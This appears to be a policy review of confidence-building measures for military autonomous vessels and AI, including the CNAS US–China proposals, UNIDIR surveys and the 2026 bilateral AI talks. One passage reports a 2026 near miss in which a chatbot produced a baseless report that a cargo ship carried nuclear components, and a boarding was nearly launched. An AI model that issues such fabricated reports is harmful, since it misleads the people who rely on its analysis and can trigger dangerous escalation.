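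Suppose a navy plans to send ten autonomous patrol boats to waters around a reef that a neighbour also claims. Under such an agreement, it might tell the neighbour's navy beforehand where the boats will operate, that they turn away from any ship that comes close, and that they never fire first. The neighbour's officers could ask what the boats do when they lose contact with their operators. If one of the boats later ran straight at a neighbour's frigate, the neighbour's navy could call the hotline and ask whether anyone had ordered it to.

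Of the proposals so far, this comes closest to advance notification of a deployment, but it takes up only part of one sentence. Horowitz and Scharre set no notice period, minimum number of vehicles or standard form. They explain the purpose better in a passage on talks between militaries, where they describe one navy telling another what to expect from an autonomous vehicle before the two meet. They prefer a private channel, where officers can ask follow-up questions and a government has less need to look tough than in a public statement. But they acknowledge that such talks are hardest to hold when two countries trust each other least and most need them.

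A navy that announces a patrol in disputed waters may also seem to be asking permission from a country whose claim it rejects, a difficulty that neither proposal discusses. The 1972 agreement largely avoided this problem because it dealt with the high seas, which neither side claimed.

Horowitz and Scharre describe their measures as "preliminary concepts" for research and discussion, and say they are not specifically advocating any of them.

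### Rules that others can see, and reasons to break them

For Horowitz and Scharre, the chief advantage of rules on conduct is that foreign officers can watch what an autonomous boat does, even though they cannot inspect its code. If two navies agree that their autonomous boats will keep a certain distance from crewed ships, each can check the other's compliance with radar. Such a rule therefore avoids Miotto's objection to measures on software.

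The two researchers also draw on maritime prize law, which European states developed between the 15th and 19th centuries. Warships and privateers (private ships with a government's licence to attack enemy trade) spent months out of reach of their governments and had to make decisions by themselves, as an autonomous vessel without a radio link must. Prize law set out which ships they could attack, how ships should identify themselves, when crews could use force, how they could seize cargo, and what they owed to the people on a captured ship.

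Ideally, a state would hurt itself by breaking such rules. The ban on refusing to take prisoners works partly this way, because enemies who expect to die if they surrender will fight to the end. But the researchers also draw their main warning from prize law. In the First World War, submarines were very effective against merchant ships, but to follow the rules they had to surface, where they were easy to attack. Governments tried to regulate submarines in the early 20th century, but the advantage of ignoring the rules was too great, and unrestricted submarine warfare followed.

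A rule for autonomous vessels could fail for the same reason. A large warship may survive the first shot and fire back, but a small uncrewed boat probably won't. The more a navy relies on such boats, the more it would give up by promising that they will never shoot first.

Existing agreements between the United States and China are another reason for doubt. The two countries signed a maritime consultation agreement in 1998 and a memorandum on encounters at sea and in the air in 2014, yet incidents continued. Horowitz and Scharre still think these agreements might be a basis for further cooperation, but they do not explain why a new agreement would succeed when the existing ones had limited effect.

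### Declarations, markings and off-limits areas

A country could unilaterally announce how its autonomous systems will behave. Horowitz and Scharre give the example of a government declaring that its autonomous ships will fire back if fired upon. If every country did this and programmed its ships never to fire first, none of the ships would start a fight. They compare the declaration to a driver's announcement that he will keep to the right and his suggestion that others do the same, which works as long as everyone wants to avoid a crash.

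Few leaders would believe a rival's declaration that a machine would start a war in response to a particular act and that nobody could stop it. Even a believable promise to return fire has risks. Captains of crewed ships often have authority to defend themselves, but they can consider whether a shot was a warning or an accident. The researchers thought the software of 2021 could not make such judgments.

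They next suggest marking autonomous systems with paint, lights, flags or a radio broadcast to show how much the systems do without an operator. Fighter pilots already do something similar when they tip a wing to show the missiles beneath it. Those missiles are real, but a navy can paint any symbol on a hull. To keep rivals away, it might mark a harmless boat as one that fires automatically.

An honest marking could also mislead, because many systems have several modes and "levels of autonomy" are hard to define. Operators have sometimes fatally misunderstood automated systems they were running themselves. The researchers cite the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, and say that such a misunderstanding may have contributed when a US Army Patriot battery shot down a US Navy jet in 2003. A foreign crew looking at a light on a mast would know much less than those operators did, and a signal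 it trusted but misread could be more dangerous than no signal.

Finally, countries could agree to keep autonomous systems out of certain areas. These might include demilitarised zones, airliner routes, places where territorial claims overlap, or other countries' exclusive economic zones (the waters up to 200 nautical miles from the coast where a state controls fishing and other resources). This would be a constraint measure, and countries would not need to give notice once they had settled the boundaries.

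Drawing the boundaries would be the hardest part, because clashes are most likely in disputed areas, where a government may fear that staying away would weaken its claim or its right to sail there. Horowitz and Scharre think the idea is most likely to succeed where both sides already accept that an area is disputed and have arrangements for keeping their forces apart.

### Gaps in the US–China rules

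Shugart's CNAS report, *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), deals with only two countries but a wider range of machines. It covers both remotely piloted and autonomous aircraft, ships and submarines, as well as loitering munitions. Shugart does not expect either country to be able to check from outside who or what is controlling a machine. This is also a reason not to mark systems by degree of autonomy, since a rival could not tell whether the marking was accurate.

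He thinks an accident between American and Chinese forces could grow into a war unusually fast. Naval warfare with missiles favours the side that attacks effectively first, and Chinese doctrine emphasises sudden attack. The two governments would also probably disagree about who was at fault, because China regards much of the sea near its coast as its own, while the United States treats it as international water.

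Existing rules for such encounters assume that somebody is on board. *Uncrewed but Confident* (Shugart, 2024), an article on the same research, describes the gaps in them. The 2014 memorandum's definitions appear to exclude uncrewed warships. The memorandum discourages crews from shining lights at the other side's bridge or lasers at its personnel, but does not address blinding an uncrewed boat's cameras or jamming its control link.

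The memorandum also discourages each side from boarding or salvaging the other's military vessels without consent. It is doubtful whether this protection covers uncrewed boats. The question matters in practice, since China seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea in December 2016.

Other agreements have similar gaps. A 2015 supplement on encounters between aircraft is ambiguous about uncrewed ones. The Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which Pacific navies agreed in 2014, does not count uncrewed vessels as warships and gives no way to communicate with them. The general rules against collisions at sea would need changes to cover matters such as lights, sound signals and the legal responsibility of a remote operator. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* points out that an uncrewed ship cannot take some of the precautions in existing agreements, such as keeping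 a lookout on duty at all times.

These gaps have grown more important as uncrewed vessels have improved. In *Caught in the Undertow*, a paper for Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's global security research centre, Baker (2025) expects the vessels to become smaller, cheaper, more robust and harder to detect. She argues that states will use them for "gray-zone" activity, meaning pressure on a rival short of open conflict, and that the vessels' poor fit with maritime law may add to unpredictable escalation.

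### Three steps and a right to suspend

Shugart recommends that the United States unilaterally declare that it will apply the 2014 memorandum, the 2015 supplement and the multinational code to its own uncrewed ships and aircraft. Allies and partners that have signed the code would make similar declarations at the same time. Shugart names nine candidates, including Australia, Japan, Indonesia and Singapore. He hopes that by moving first these countries will set the terms of the debate and put pressure on China to follow, but he admits that China might become more suspicious of rules that the United States had introduced.

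Next, the two countries would use their existing maritime talks to make a small amendment to their agreements, stating explicitly that uncrewed vehicles are included. Both would then promise to follow international guidance as far as practicable while they waited for the UN's shipping and aviation agencies to revise the general rules.

The last step is a fuller agreement, and Shugart's report includes draft wording for it. CNAS (2024) listed the agreement's main provisions when it announced the report. Each side would supply radio frequencies on which crewed ships and aircraft could contact its uncrewed ones, where feasible. Neither side would blind the sensors that the other's uncrewed vehicles use to navigate and avoid collisions, or interfere with those vehicles' control links. Uncrewed aircraft would fly in a way that minimised danger to other aircraft, and no uncrewed ship, aircraft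 or submarine would carry nuclear weapons. Horowitz and Scharre had also considered such a ban.

Shugart adds two provisions that would require the countries to notify each other. One is a way to report that an uncrewed vehicle has "gone rogue" and no longer responds to its operators. The other is an agreement on types of area where uncrewed vehicles would operate only unarmed. He doubts that either country would accept permanent restrictions in named places, so one or both militaries would announce the areas when a crisis began.

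Every step includes a right to suspend commitments or make exemptions. The United States would reserve the right to suspend its declaration at any time, and both countries would have the same right under the amended agreements. Under the fuller agreement, either country could exempt uncrewed systems from all the rules except the ban on nuclear weapons, for as long as it needed to.

This makes the measures easier to accept, since neither navy would have to follow them in a war. It also weakens them in the days before a war, when an accident would do the most harm. A suspension would be alarming because the other side could take it as a sign that an attack was coming. To avoid giving that impression, a navy might keep the rules formally in force but quietly ignore them.

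### The Spratly Islands exercise

CNAS tested the proposals at a workshop in Washington in 2023. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University's Hoover Institution ran an exercise set in 2030. In the scenario, China is holding live-fire exercises in the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, and the United States sends a carrier strike group to support the Philippines. Both sides have many uncrewed vessels and aircraft in the area, and war seems close.

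The participants included American officials, serving and retired officers, diplomats, academics and staff of AI companies. Founders Pledge, a charitable funder that had given the project $100,000, reports in *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* that they split into groups, and each group imagined how the crisis would go if the two countries had already adopted a particular set of measures. In principle, if the crisis went better in the groups with stronger measures, the measures might be the reason.

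The participants concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt the rules even if China refused to adopt them or later broke them. According to Breaking Defense, Shugart argued that the United States would give up little, because it would probably program its vehicles to behave this way anyway, and that a public declaration would put some pressure on China. He also argued that predictable American vehicles would at least not add to the confusion, just as a careful driver has fewer accidents even among reckless drivers.

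However, Shugart reports from the exercise that the measures may be ineffective in a full crisis, and that uncrewed vehicles might then help to keep the peace because they are expendable. A government that wants to show resolve can shoot down a drone without killing anyone, and the other government can accept that loss more easily than the deaths of sailors. Shugart calls this a "half-rung" on the ladder of escalation.

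This is hard to reconcile with his own proposals, since a rule against interfering with uncrewed vehicles would forbid some of the milder ways of using the half-rung, such as jamming a drone or blinding its cameras. The right to suspend partly resolves the conflict, but it removes the rule when relations are worst.

The exercise gives only limited support for either conclusion. The participants imagined what Chinese commanders would do, and experts who had spent the day discussing such measures may have thought about them more than commanders in a real crisis would. The field was also very new. Founders Pledge reports that one participant said people had probably spent more hours on the subject that day than on all previous days combined.

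### How earlier agreements held up

The record Shugart cites is mixed. The Incidents at Sea Agreement reduced the number and severity of collisions and near-collisions between the American and Soviet navies. But in the 1980s, more than ten years after the two countries signed it, Soviet warships were still "shouldering" American ships, or pushing against them to force them off course. Shugart cites a newspaper report of two Soviet warships bumping US Navy vessels in February 1988.

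Chinese warships have come dangerously close to American ones several times despite the 2014 memorandum, including in the South China Sea in 2018 and the Taiwan Strait in June 2023. A speaker at a Brookings (2023) discussion of such encounters the following month said that Chinese forces were increasingly responding to American patrols with "unsafe and unprofessional behavior". The speaker added that the greater frequency of encounters alone was unsurprising, because China's navy had grown and now operated further from home.

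India and China had agreements to limit their forces along their disputed border, but their troops still fought deadly clashes there starting in 2020. The soldiers mostly used fists and clubs instead of guns, and both CNAS reports suggest the agreements kept deaths down. By 2024, though, some Indians considered the agreements almost meaningless because both armies regularly broke them.

In March 2023, a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea and then collided with it, and the drone was lost. Shugart argues that the Russian pilot's actions would have violated the 1972 agreement if the drone had carried a crew. The incident shows a gap in the rules, but Shugart concedes that closing it probably would not have saved the drone, since a state that wants to break an agreement can do so.

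Shugart also lists the risk that a navy that believes a rival has violated a rule in a crisis may feel entitled to retaliate more strongly than it would have without the rule. This is a particular danger with uncrewed vehicles, because a software fault could look like a deliberate violation.

### Which provisions require a notice

Most of the measures in both proposals govern conduct. Only the sharing of information about deployments, proposed in the 2021 paper, would give a rival advance notice of a planned movement.

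| Provision | Proposal | When a state would tell the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Information about deployments in disputed areas | 2021 | Before the deployment |
| Hotline and military consultation | 2021 | During or after an incident |
| Report of a vehicle out of control | 2024 | When control is lost |
| Areas for unarmed vehicles only | 2024 | On declaring the area in a crisis |
| Suspension of the rules | 2024 | On suspending them |
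| Declaration of how systems will behave | Both | Once, in public |
| Marking by degree of autonomy | 2021 | No message, but a constant signal on the vehicle |
| Off-limits areas | 2021 | No notice |
| Rules of the road | Both | No notice |
| No blinding of sensors or control systems | 2024 | No notice |
| No nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles | Both | No notice |

Shugart's project did consider advance information. According to Founders Pledge, the draft that participants read before the workshop included the question of what the two countries should share, with the deployment of autonomous systems in disputed areas as an example. None of the report's main recommendations covers this. Shugart mentions "additional information exchange provisions" as part of the fullest agreement, but doesn't explain what they would contain.

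This may be because he prefers rules that each side can check. The crew of an American destroyer could see whether a Chinese boat kept its distance, but they would struggle to tell whether a notice listing twenty boats had left out another thirty.

The report of a vehicle out of control is the most useful notice on the list. It would help a captain who sees an uncrewed boat turn towards the ship and has a minute to decide why. If the boat broadcast a standard distress signal when it lost contact with its operators, the warning could reach the captain in time, whereas a call between two capitals probably would not. The signal would work only if navies used it honestly. A navy could fake it to bring a boat closer to a warship than one plainly under orders could get, and few captains would trust the signal after that.

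### Chinese interest and Chinese objections

In February 2020, before either CNAS paper appeared, Zhou Bo, then a senior colonel in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), argued in the *New York Times* for confidence-building measures between China and the United States, including on military AI, and cited the 1972 agreement as an example. Horowitz and Scharre take this as a sign that at least some people in the Chinese military might cooperate. However, Zhou's article did not commit the Chinese government to anything.

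American and Chinese experts have also discussed the subject in unofficial (Track II) talks. Some participants in the 2023 workshop had recently attended one of these talks, and told the others which measures they thought the Chinese side might accept. Participants in such talks cannot bind their governments, so the talks carry little risk but also achieve little until officials take up the ideas.

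The larger obstacle may be that the United States and China disagree about what the talks are for. The United States wants military channels to work in a crisis. Shugart argues that Chinese officials see the channels as a reward for better American behaviour. He also thinks they try to discourage American operations near China by making them feel risky. If he is right, a rule that made encounters safer would reduce the pressure China wants to apply. China also tends to want trust before it accepts verification, whereas Western governments usually see verification as a way to build trust.

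A recent Chinese statement fits this explanation. Officers from both countries met in Hawaii in May 2026 to review how they were following the rules for encounters. China Daily's *To show its sincerity for talks, US should rein in its allies* (2026) reports that the PLA condemned "close-in reconnaissance and harassment targeting China" in its statement on the meeting. Uncrewed aircraft and boats are well suited to close reconnaissance, so China might see an agreement that protected them as a licence for the reconnaissance it wants to stop.

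### Official talks in 2026

The military channels were in regular use again by 2026. Talks under the 1998 maritime agreement stopped in 2022, according to the South China Morning Post, but later resumed. The two militaries held their annual meeting under the agreement in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026. Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026) reports that they reviewed the past year's compliance with the rules for air and sea encounters and set an agenda for a working group in 2027.

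Earlier that month, on 2 and 3 November, a separate working group on crisis communication met in Washington. Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), which draws on the US Department of War, reports that the two sides discussed additional channels and ways to communicate quickly. A Chinese defence ministry spokesperson said the aim was to avoid "misunderstanding and miscalculation", according to Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026). None of these public accounts mentions AI or uncrewed vehicles. But the Shanghai meeting is the kind of forum where Shugart wanted to negotiate his small amendments, so the countries would not need a new one.

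Talks about AI have run separately. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the two presidents agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Officials then discussed AI during trade consultations in September, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

Later that month, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. They are nearly identical, except that the White House uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term.

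The new channel is for reporting incidents, but it has a different purpose from the CNAS proposals. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that either country should be able to send a prompt warning about a serious incident involving its AI models. An uncrewed boat that strayed towards a destroyer might not count as such an incident, and the announcements do not require either country to report military deployments. In mid-November, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*.

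*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), an article for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American research group, argues that the two governments need a habit of talking before an AI crisis occurs. The annual meetings of the American and Soviet navies gave their officers such a habit, but a line that officials opened only in an emergency would not create one.

The governments also appear to disagree about what to report. A commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) ("What exactly did China and the US discuss on AI?"), describes a dispute over who decides that an incident is a serious threat to national security, and whether one country may set the warning threshold alone. According to the commentary, China insists on equal terms.

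The same commentary relays a CNN report of a near miss in spring 2026. An American military intelligence analyst used a chatbot to examine a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and the chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons components to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and neither government has linked the case to the new channel.

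Rules for uncrewed ships and aircraft would not have helped here, because the error was in a report on an analyst's screen. The Americans also found the error themselves before anyone boarded the ship. Whether the United States would have to tell China about a similar mistake in future depends on a threshold that the two governments had not made public by mid-November.

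## UNIDIR's list of measures and its survey of governments

A few researchers wrote the proposals for the OSCE and for the American and Chinese navies, and they largely had to guess what governments would accept. In May 2024 the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), an autonomous institute within the UN that relies on voluntary funding, asked government delegates to score each measure on a list of ten for AI. The list did not include advance notification, although UNIDIR publications from before and after the survey mention it.

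### Publishing the rules for decision-support software

In an earlier UNIDIR paper, *Modernizing Arms Control*, Persi Paoli, Vignard and colleagues (2020) examined which of the usual arms control tools could apply to AI for decision support. They thought governments were unlikely to negotiate a single new treaty on military AI in the near future, and that voluntary steps had better short-term prospects.

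Their main suggestion was that governments publish the rules they apply to such software. These would include AI strategies and directives, guidelines on testing and data handling, and an account of how lawyers review a system, but not the lawyers' conclusions. A neighbour could then judge how carefully an army checks its software, but would not learn where or when the army was using it. A government with no rules of its own could copy the published ones.

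The 2020 report cites the Hague Code of Conduct as an example of a code of conduct. Its members, then 135 states, notify one another before they launch ballistic missiles or space rockets, and describe their policies once a year. Persi Paoli and colleagues do not propose a version for AI. A version for decision-support software would be hard to write, because a launch happens at a known moment, whereas a headquarters may run its planning software all day with no outward sign.

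They cited the Biological Weapons Convention as an example of exchanges between governments. Its members agreed in 1986 to share information that might dispel suspicion, though many have since submitted little. Military AI had no such convention, so they expected governments to keep meeting in whatever settings were available. They thought the contacts officials made at these meetings were often more valuable than what was said there.

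### From a map of risks to a list of measures

UNIDIR then began a project on confidence-building measures for AI, run by its researcher Ioana Puscas. In a framing paper, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, Puscas (2022) planned two phases. The first would map the risks of military AI, and the second would bring governments and others together to discuss which measures might reduce them.

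The framing paper shows why the risks needed sorting. If software sends supplies to the wrong unit, the mistake might not raise tension with an enemy. A drone that strays into a neighbour's airspace during a crisis could have much more serious consequences, as could software that mistakes civilian buses for military vehicles and passes the error to a drone's remote operators.

The paper also describes the autonomous incidents agreement that Horowitz and Scharre had suggested a year earlier, and lists sharing information about deployments as one of the agreement's provisions. So the project included the idea of telling other states where autonomous systems are being deployed from the beginning.

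The first phase ended in October 2023 with a classification of risks. Puscas summarises the classification in the project's final report, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which has the same main title as the framing paper. One group comes from the technology, since AI systems may behave unsafely, attackers may tamper with them, and people may use them badly. The other group covers risks to international security, namely miscalculation, escalation and the spread of dangerous capabilities. Notice of an exercise could reduce the risk of miscalculation and escalation, but it would not make any system safer or harder to tamper with.

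By 2024 the project had also grown beyond military AI to cover any use of AI that affects international peace and security. This may have drawn attention away from exercises and deployments, which only armed forces carry out.

### Notification in the typology

Before suggesting anything for AI, Puscas sorts the measures that states have agreed in other fields into actions to take and actions to avoid. The first group contains transparency measures, such as exchanges of information, notifications and visits, and cooperation measures, such as contact points, consultations and help with training. The second contains constraint measures. Her example is the 1999 version of the Vienna Document, which restricted how many exercises of more than 40,000 troops or 900 tanks a state could hold in three years.

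Notifications have their own row in this typology, and every example in it comes from outer space. In 2013 a UN expert group recommended that states warn one another about planned manoeuvres that might endanger other spacecraft, high-risk objects falling out of orbit, emergencies, and the deliberate break-up of objects in space. In each case, states give notice because of a danger to others, regardless of the technology in the spacecraft. A rule for autonomous systems could follow the same pattern. For example, a navy might have to give notice before its uncrewed boats operate close to another country's ships, however intelligent the boats are.

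Notification also features prominently in the report's history, which covers the Helsinki commitments of 1975 and a 2017 recommendation by the UN Disarmament Commission that states announce major military manoeuvres in advance. A UN collection of tested military measures also includes advance notification. Puscas says the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement has provisions on notifying naval exercises, but this overstates the agreement's rule on warning mariners.

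She adds that promising to give notice involves some restraint, because a government that promises to announce troop movements in an area has in effect promised not to make unannounced ones there. She still counts such a promise as transparency because she uses "constraint" only for measures that states worded as limits from the start.

### Ten suggestions, without notification

Puscas calls her list "food for thought" and says it does not necessarily represent UNIDIR's position. Four of the ten suggestions would spread good practice. States would write national AI strategies, promote legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons, share what they learn from testing AI systems, and fund civilian research on AI safety and cybersecurity. Under two others, technical experts would work out common definitions and safety standards, and armed forces would discuss doctrine and rules of engagement with one another.

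Three more measures deal with dangerous uses. States could make joint declarations on high-risk applications, perhaps agreeing not to use AI for certain purposes. They could write a code of conduct for autonomous weapons, with "rules of the road" and red lines for deployment. They could work to keep AI away from people who would misuse it. The last suggestion is to set up a group of governmental experts, for example through the UN General Assembly, to develop further measures.

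The talks between armed forces come closest to advance notice. Officers would meet at an agreed interval, perhaps once a year, to discuss situations in which autonomous systems might escalate a conflict. Suppose two neighbours meet every March, and one explains that its border drones turn back when they lose contact with their operators. In September it sends fifty of them to the border. The other side has a useful, rough idea of how the drones should behave, but the meeting gave it no notice of the deployment.

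Incident reporting is less prominent and is not a separate item on the list. Puscas gives a reporting mechanism or database as an example of a narrow safety measure that states might start with, and mentions methods of reporting as a topic for unofficial talks between scientists. The list also omits contact points, although the typology includes several examples of them from cyber security and space.

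The report gives no reason for leaving out notification. One obstacle raised when delegates discussed the list was that AI has no agreed definition and is not a single technology or capability. Participants replied that states had agreed measures for outer space without defining a space weapon. That is encouraging for a code of conduct but helps less with notification, because anyone can recognise a rocket launch without a definition, but not an exercise that uses AI. The governments at Helsinki could base notification on the number of soldiers, but a rule about "AI exercises" would need some other trigger.

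### How delegates scored the list

UNIDIR held the private workshop at the end of May 2024. Delegates came from all the UN's regional groups, but Puscas does not name their countries or say how many took part. The workshop followed the Chatham House Rule, so participants could repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

The delegates voted twice on each option, first on its acceptability (whether it was politically acceptable and feasible) and then on its impact (the good it could be expected to do). The scores were 1 for none, 2 for low, 3 for moderate and 4 for high. Six of the ten measures came in two versions, making sixteen options. The table gives the average scores for twelve of them.

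| Option | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to writing a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Share good practice on writing strategies | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Publish lessons from testing AI | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Unofficial talks between scientists | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Military dialogue on situations that may escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Military dialogue on uses other than weapons | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Train or fund experts who review weapons | 3.3 | 3.4 |
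| Agree principles or limits for high-risk uses | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Publish how the state conducts legal reviews | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Code of conduct for autonomous weapons | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| New international mechanism on AI safety | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| New expert group on confidence-building measures | 2.5 | 2.7 |

National strategies were the most acceptable measure, and Puscas suggests this is partly because they are politically easy for a government to adopt. A state can write one alone, in its own words, without changing how it acts towards its rivals. The delegates seem to have recognised this, since they scored strategies noticeably lower for impact.

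Agreed principles or limits for high-risk uses, by contrast, had the highest impact score in the survey, 3.6, but scored only 3.2 for acceptability. Puscas attributes the difference to the commitment involved, because the outcome could be a politically binding document. Military dialogue, which also deals with high-risk uses but requires governments only to talk, scored well on both scales.

The new expert group came last on both scales. Some governments may have feared that it would duplicate existing talks, and small delegations already struggle to staff the meetings they have. One view at the workshop was that states should avoid "the proliferation of non-proliferation discussions". But some delegates gave high scores to the other proposed new body, the mechanism on AI safety.

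The code of conduct may have lost support because of the Geneva talks, where some governments were pursuing a treaty on autonomous weapons. Puscas thinks these governments saw merit in the code but did not want to weaken their case for the treaty.

These differences are small. If twenty people voted, two of them scoring an option one point higher would raise its average by 0.1, which is the gap between several neighbouring rows. Fourteen of the sixteen options averaged 3 or more for acceptability, so the delegates found nearly all of them acceptable to some degree. Their votes were also not binding on anyone. Puscas presents the results as illustrative and warns that a larger group might have answered differently.

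### What the scores suggest about notification

Nobody at the workshop scored notification, so its place in the table is a guess. Notification would need no new institution, because governments could send notices through embassies or existing military channels. This would avoid the objection that defeated the expert group.

However, a government that agreed to notification would take on more than it would under most of the options on the list. It would have to give notice for one exercise after another and reveal what particular forces are about to do. The scores for the two options on legal reviews give a rough idea of how governments feel about disclosure. Delegates preferred training other countries' reviewers, at 3.3, to publishing how their own reviews work, at 3.0. Puscas infers that states may be less inclined to share information about their own processes. An outline of a legal procedure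 is much less sensitive than the date and place of a drone deployment, so notification might well have scored below 3.

The averages are an even weaker guide to what rivals would do. The average across all participants could be high even if no two rivals would exchange any messages, and the published results do not break the votes down by country or region.

Puscas recommends tabletop exercises with concrete scenarios as a next step. In one of these, organisers could test notification by telling only half the groups before an autonomous patrol appears near a border, then comparing how the two halves react.

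### One line in the 2025 road map

In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in the military domain, and UNIDIR drew its research together in a plan of ten recommendations. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025) lists possible confidence-building measures, including "notification regimes for certain AI-enabled exercises or deployments" to avoid misinterpretation.

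This is the most direct call for advance notification of military AI in any of the proposals so far, and unlike Horowitz and Scharre's suggestion, it covers exercises as well as deployments. But the road map mentions it in only a single phrase and does not specify how many days' notice a state should give, who would receive the notice or what it should contain.

A great deal depends on the word "certain", which the road map leaves governments to define. Persi Paoli and colleagues describe armed forces using AI for logistics, maintenance, training and office tasks as well as for drones and intelligence. An exercise in which software plans fuel deliveries is AI-enabled in their sense, and so is one in which fifty drones search for targets by themselves. If states had to announce both, they would soon be announcing almost everything, and the important notices would be hard to pick out. A workable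 rule would have to name the systems or activities that neighbours find alarming.

Alongside notification, the list suggests that states could exchange information voluntarily, form joint groups of military experts to share good practice on safety, and create a mechanism for reporting incidents and near misses involving AI. The reporting mechanism, which Puscas gave as a passing example in 2024, is now a proposal. Its stated aim is to help states learn from one another's failures, so a report can wait for a full investigation. Reassuring a neighbour after a drone crosses the border would require a message within minutes.

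The road map also recommends how each government should handle incidents domestically. Armed forces would keep detailed logs of decisions about AI systems and report malfunctions up the chain of command. After an accident, the government would consider bringing in technical experts to investigate, and would publish the findings and any corrections when possible. A state that did this would have reliable information to give its neighbours, whereas without logs it might not know whether its own drone had malfunctioned or followed orders.

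Persi Paoli and colleagues place notification and the other shared measures under a new UN process on military AI. That could be awkward, because delegates in 2024 showed little enthusiasm for a new expert group. But the researchers add that states could carry out each measure on its own. They also encourage regional organisations, such as the African Union, the European Union, the ASEAN Regional Forum and the Organization of American States, to develop measures that suit local conditions. Their examples do not include the OSCE, though it already has a notification system for exercises.

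### Reactions from five regions

UNIDIR heard from a wider group of governments in 2025, when it ran five regional consultations for Spain, South Korea and the Netherlands. It held them in Seoul, Geneva, Islamabad, Nairobi and New York between May and December, ahead of an international summit on military AI in February 2026. Afina's 2026 report on these meetings, *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*, summarises the views of officials, companies, academics and civil society groups.

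Participants made the strongest case for measures between rival states when commenting on South Asia. They described regional tension and a lack of mutual trust, and worried that AI could speed up a conventional conflict until somebody used nuclear weapons. Some said that recent escalation in the region had already shown this danger. They wanted confidence-building measures in response. Advance notice of a drone deployment near a disputed border would be one such measure.

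Concerns differed in other regions. Many African governments worried mainly that armed groups would get hold of AI. In Latin America and the Caribbean, several participants said that their region had no conflicts between states and that their armed forces mostly did other work, such as building infrastructure. Some participants across the regions considered civil wars a greater threat to their security than wars between countries. Notices between governments do little about these problems, since insurgent groups don't send or receive them. Support for a global notification system might therefore be strongest in a few tense regions, where it would also be hardest to negotiate.

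Incident reporting had broader appeal. In discussions of human control over AI, participants recommended sharing incident reports and setting up hotlines. Others said that agencies within one government need to notify each other of incidents, as they do in cyber security. For example, a foreign ministry cannot explain a stray drone to a neighbouring country if the air force has not told it about the drone.

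UNIDIR also had participants work through a fictional conflict. In one part, they considered what to do after an AI system had caused unintended harm, first when it had worked as designed and then when it had malfunctioned. Their suggestions included suspending the system at once and sending a team to retrace the decisions, find the fault and check whether anyone had interfered with the system. They also wanted governments to communicate with the states concerned, including neighbours and allies, to restore trust. Some thought governments could report such cases internationally so that others could learn from them.

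These answers are more concrete than the 2024 scores because participants were considering a particular accident. They still leave open how soon a government should call its neighbour. If it waits until investigators have found the fault, it will have a better explanation but may be too late to prevent retaliation. The answers also come from only four regions. The Geneva meeting, which covered Europe and North America, skipped this part for lack of time. The exercise therefore did not record those governments' views on reporting incidents, though many of them belong to the OSCE and already have a procedure for it.

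In another part of the exercise, participants imagined buying three AI systems and chose three safeguards for each from a list of ten. Full information from the supplier about training data and tests was popular in every region. Regular audits by an independent outsider got few votes, and Afina reports that participants worried about confidentiality. Participants at the Islamabad meeting, which was for West Asia and the Middle East, gave outside audits almost no votes, while Europeans and North Americans were more open to them. A government that hesitates to show a system to an auditor it hired will probably be even more reluctant to tell a rival how the system failed.

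## What the 2023 Political Declaration asks states to disclose

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is a two-page, non-binding document that the United States initiated in 2023. More than fifty governments had endorsed it by May 2024, when delegates scored UNIDIR's list. Endorsing states promise to publish some information about how they implement the declaration and to keep discussing military AI with one another. They do not promise to give notice of exercises, tests or deployments, and no clause refers to a conventional arms agreement.

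### From twelve practices to ten measures

The US State Department announced the first version of the declaration on 16 February 2023, at a summit on military AI in The Hague. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note in the American Journal of International Law, traces the declaration's contents to the Pentagon's rules for AI and NATO's similar principles. By the end of October, the State Department had not announced any other endorsing states.

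American officials revised the text to win more support, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* lists the twelve practices in the February version. The November version, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs provides in full as *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, has ten measures and ends with a list of promises.

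| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Principles for military AI | States adopt, publish and implement them | States adopt and implement them |
| Records of how developers built a system | Auditable, without saying by whom | Transparent to and auditable by the state's own defence personnel |
| Exports of military AI | A subject for discussion | Not mentioned |
| Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Included | Not mentioned |
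| Users' tendency to trust machines too much | Not mentioned | Covered in training |

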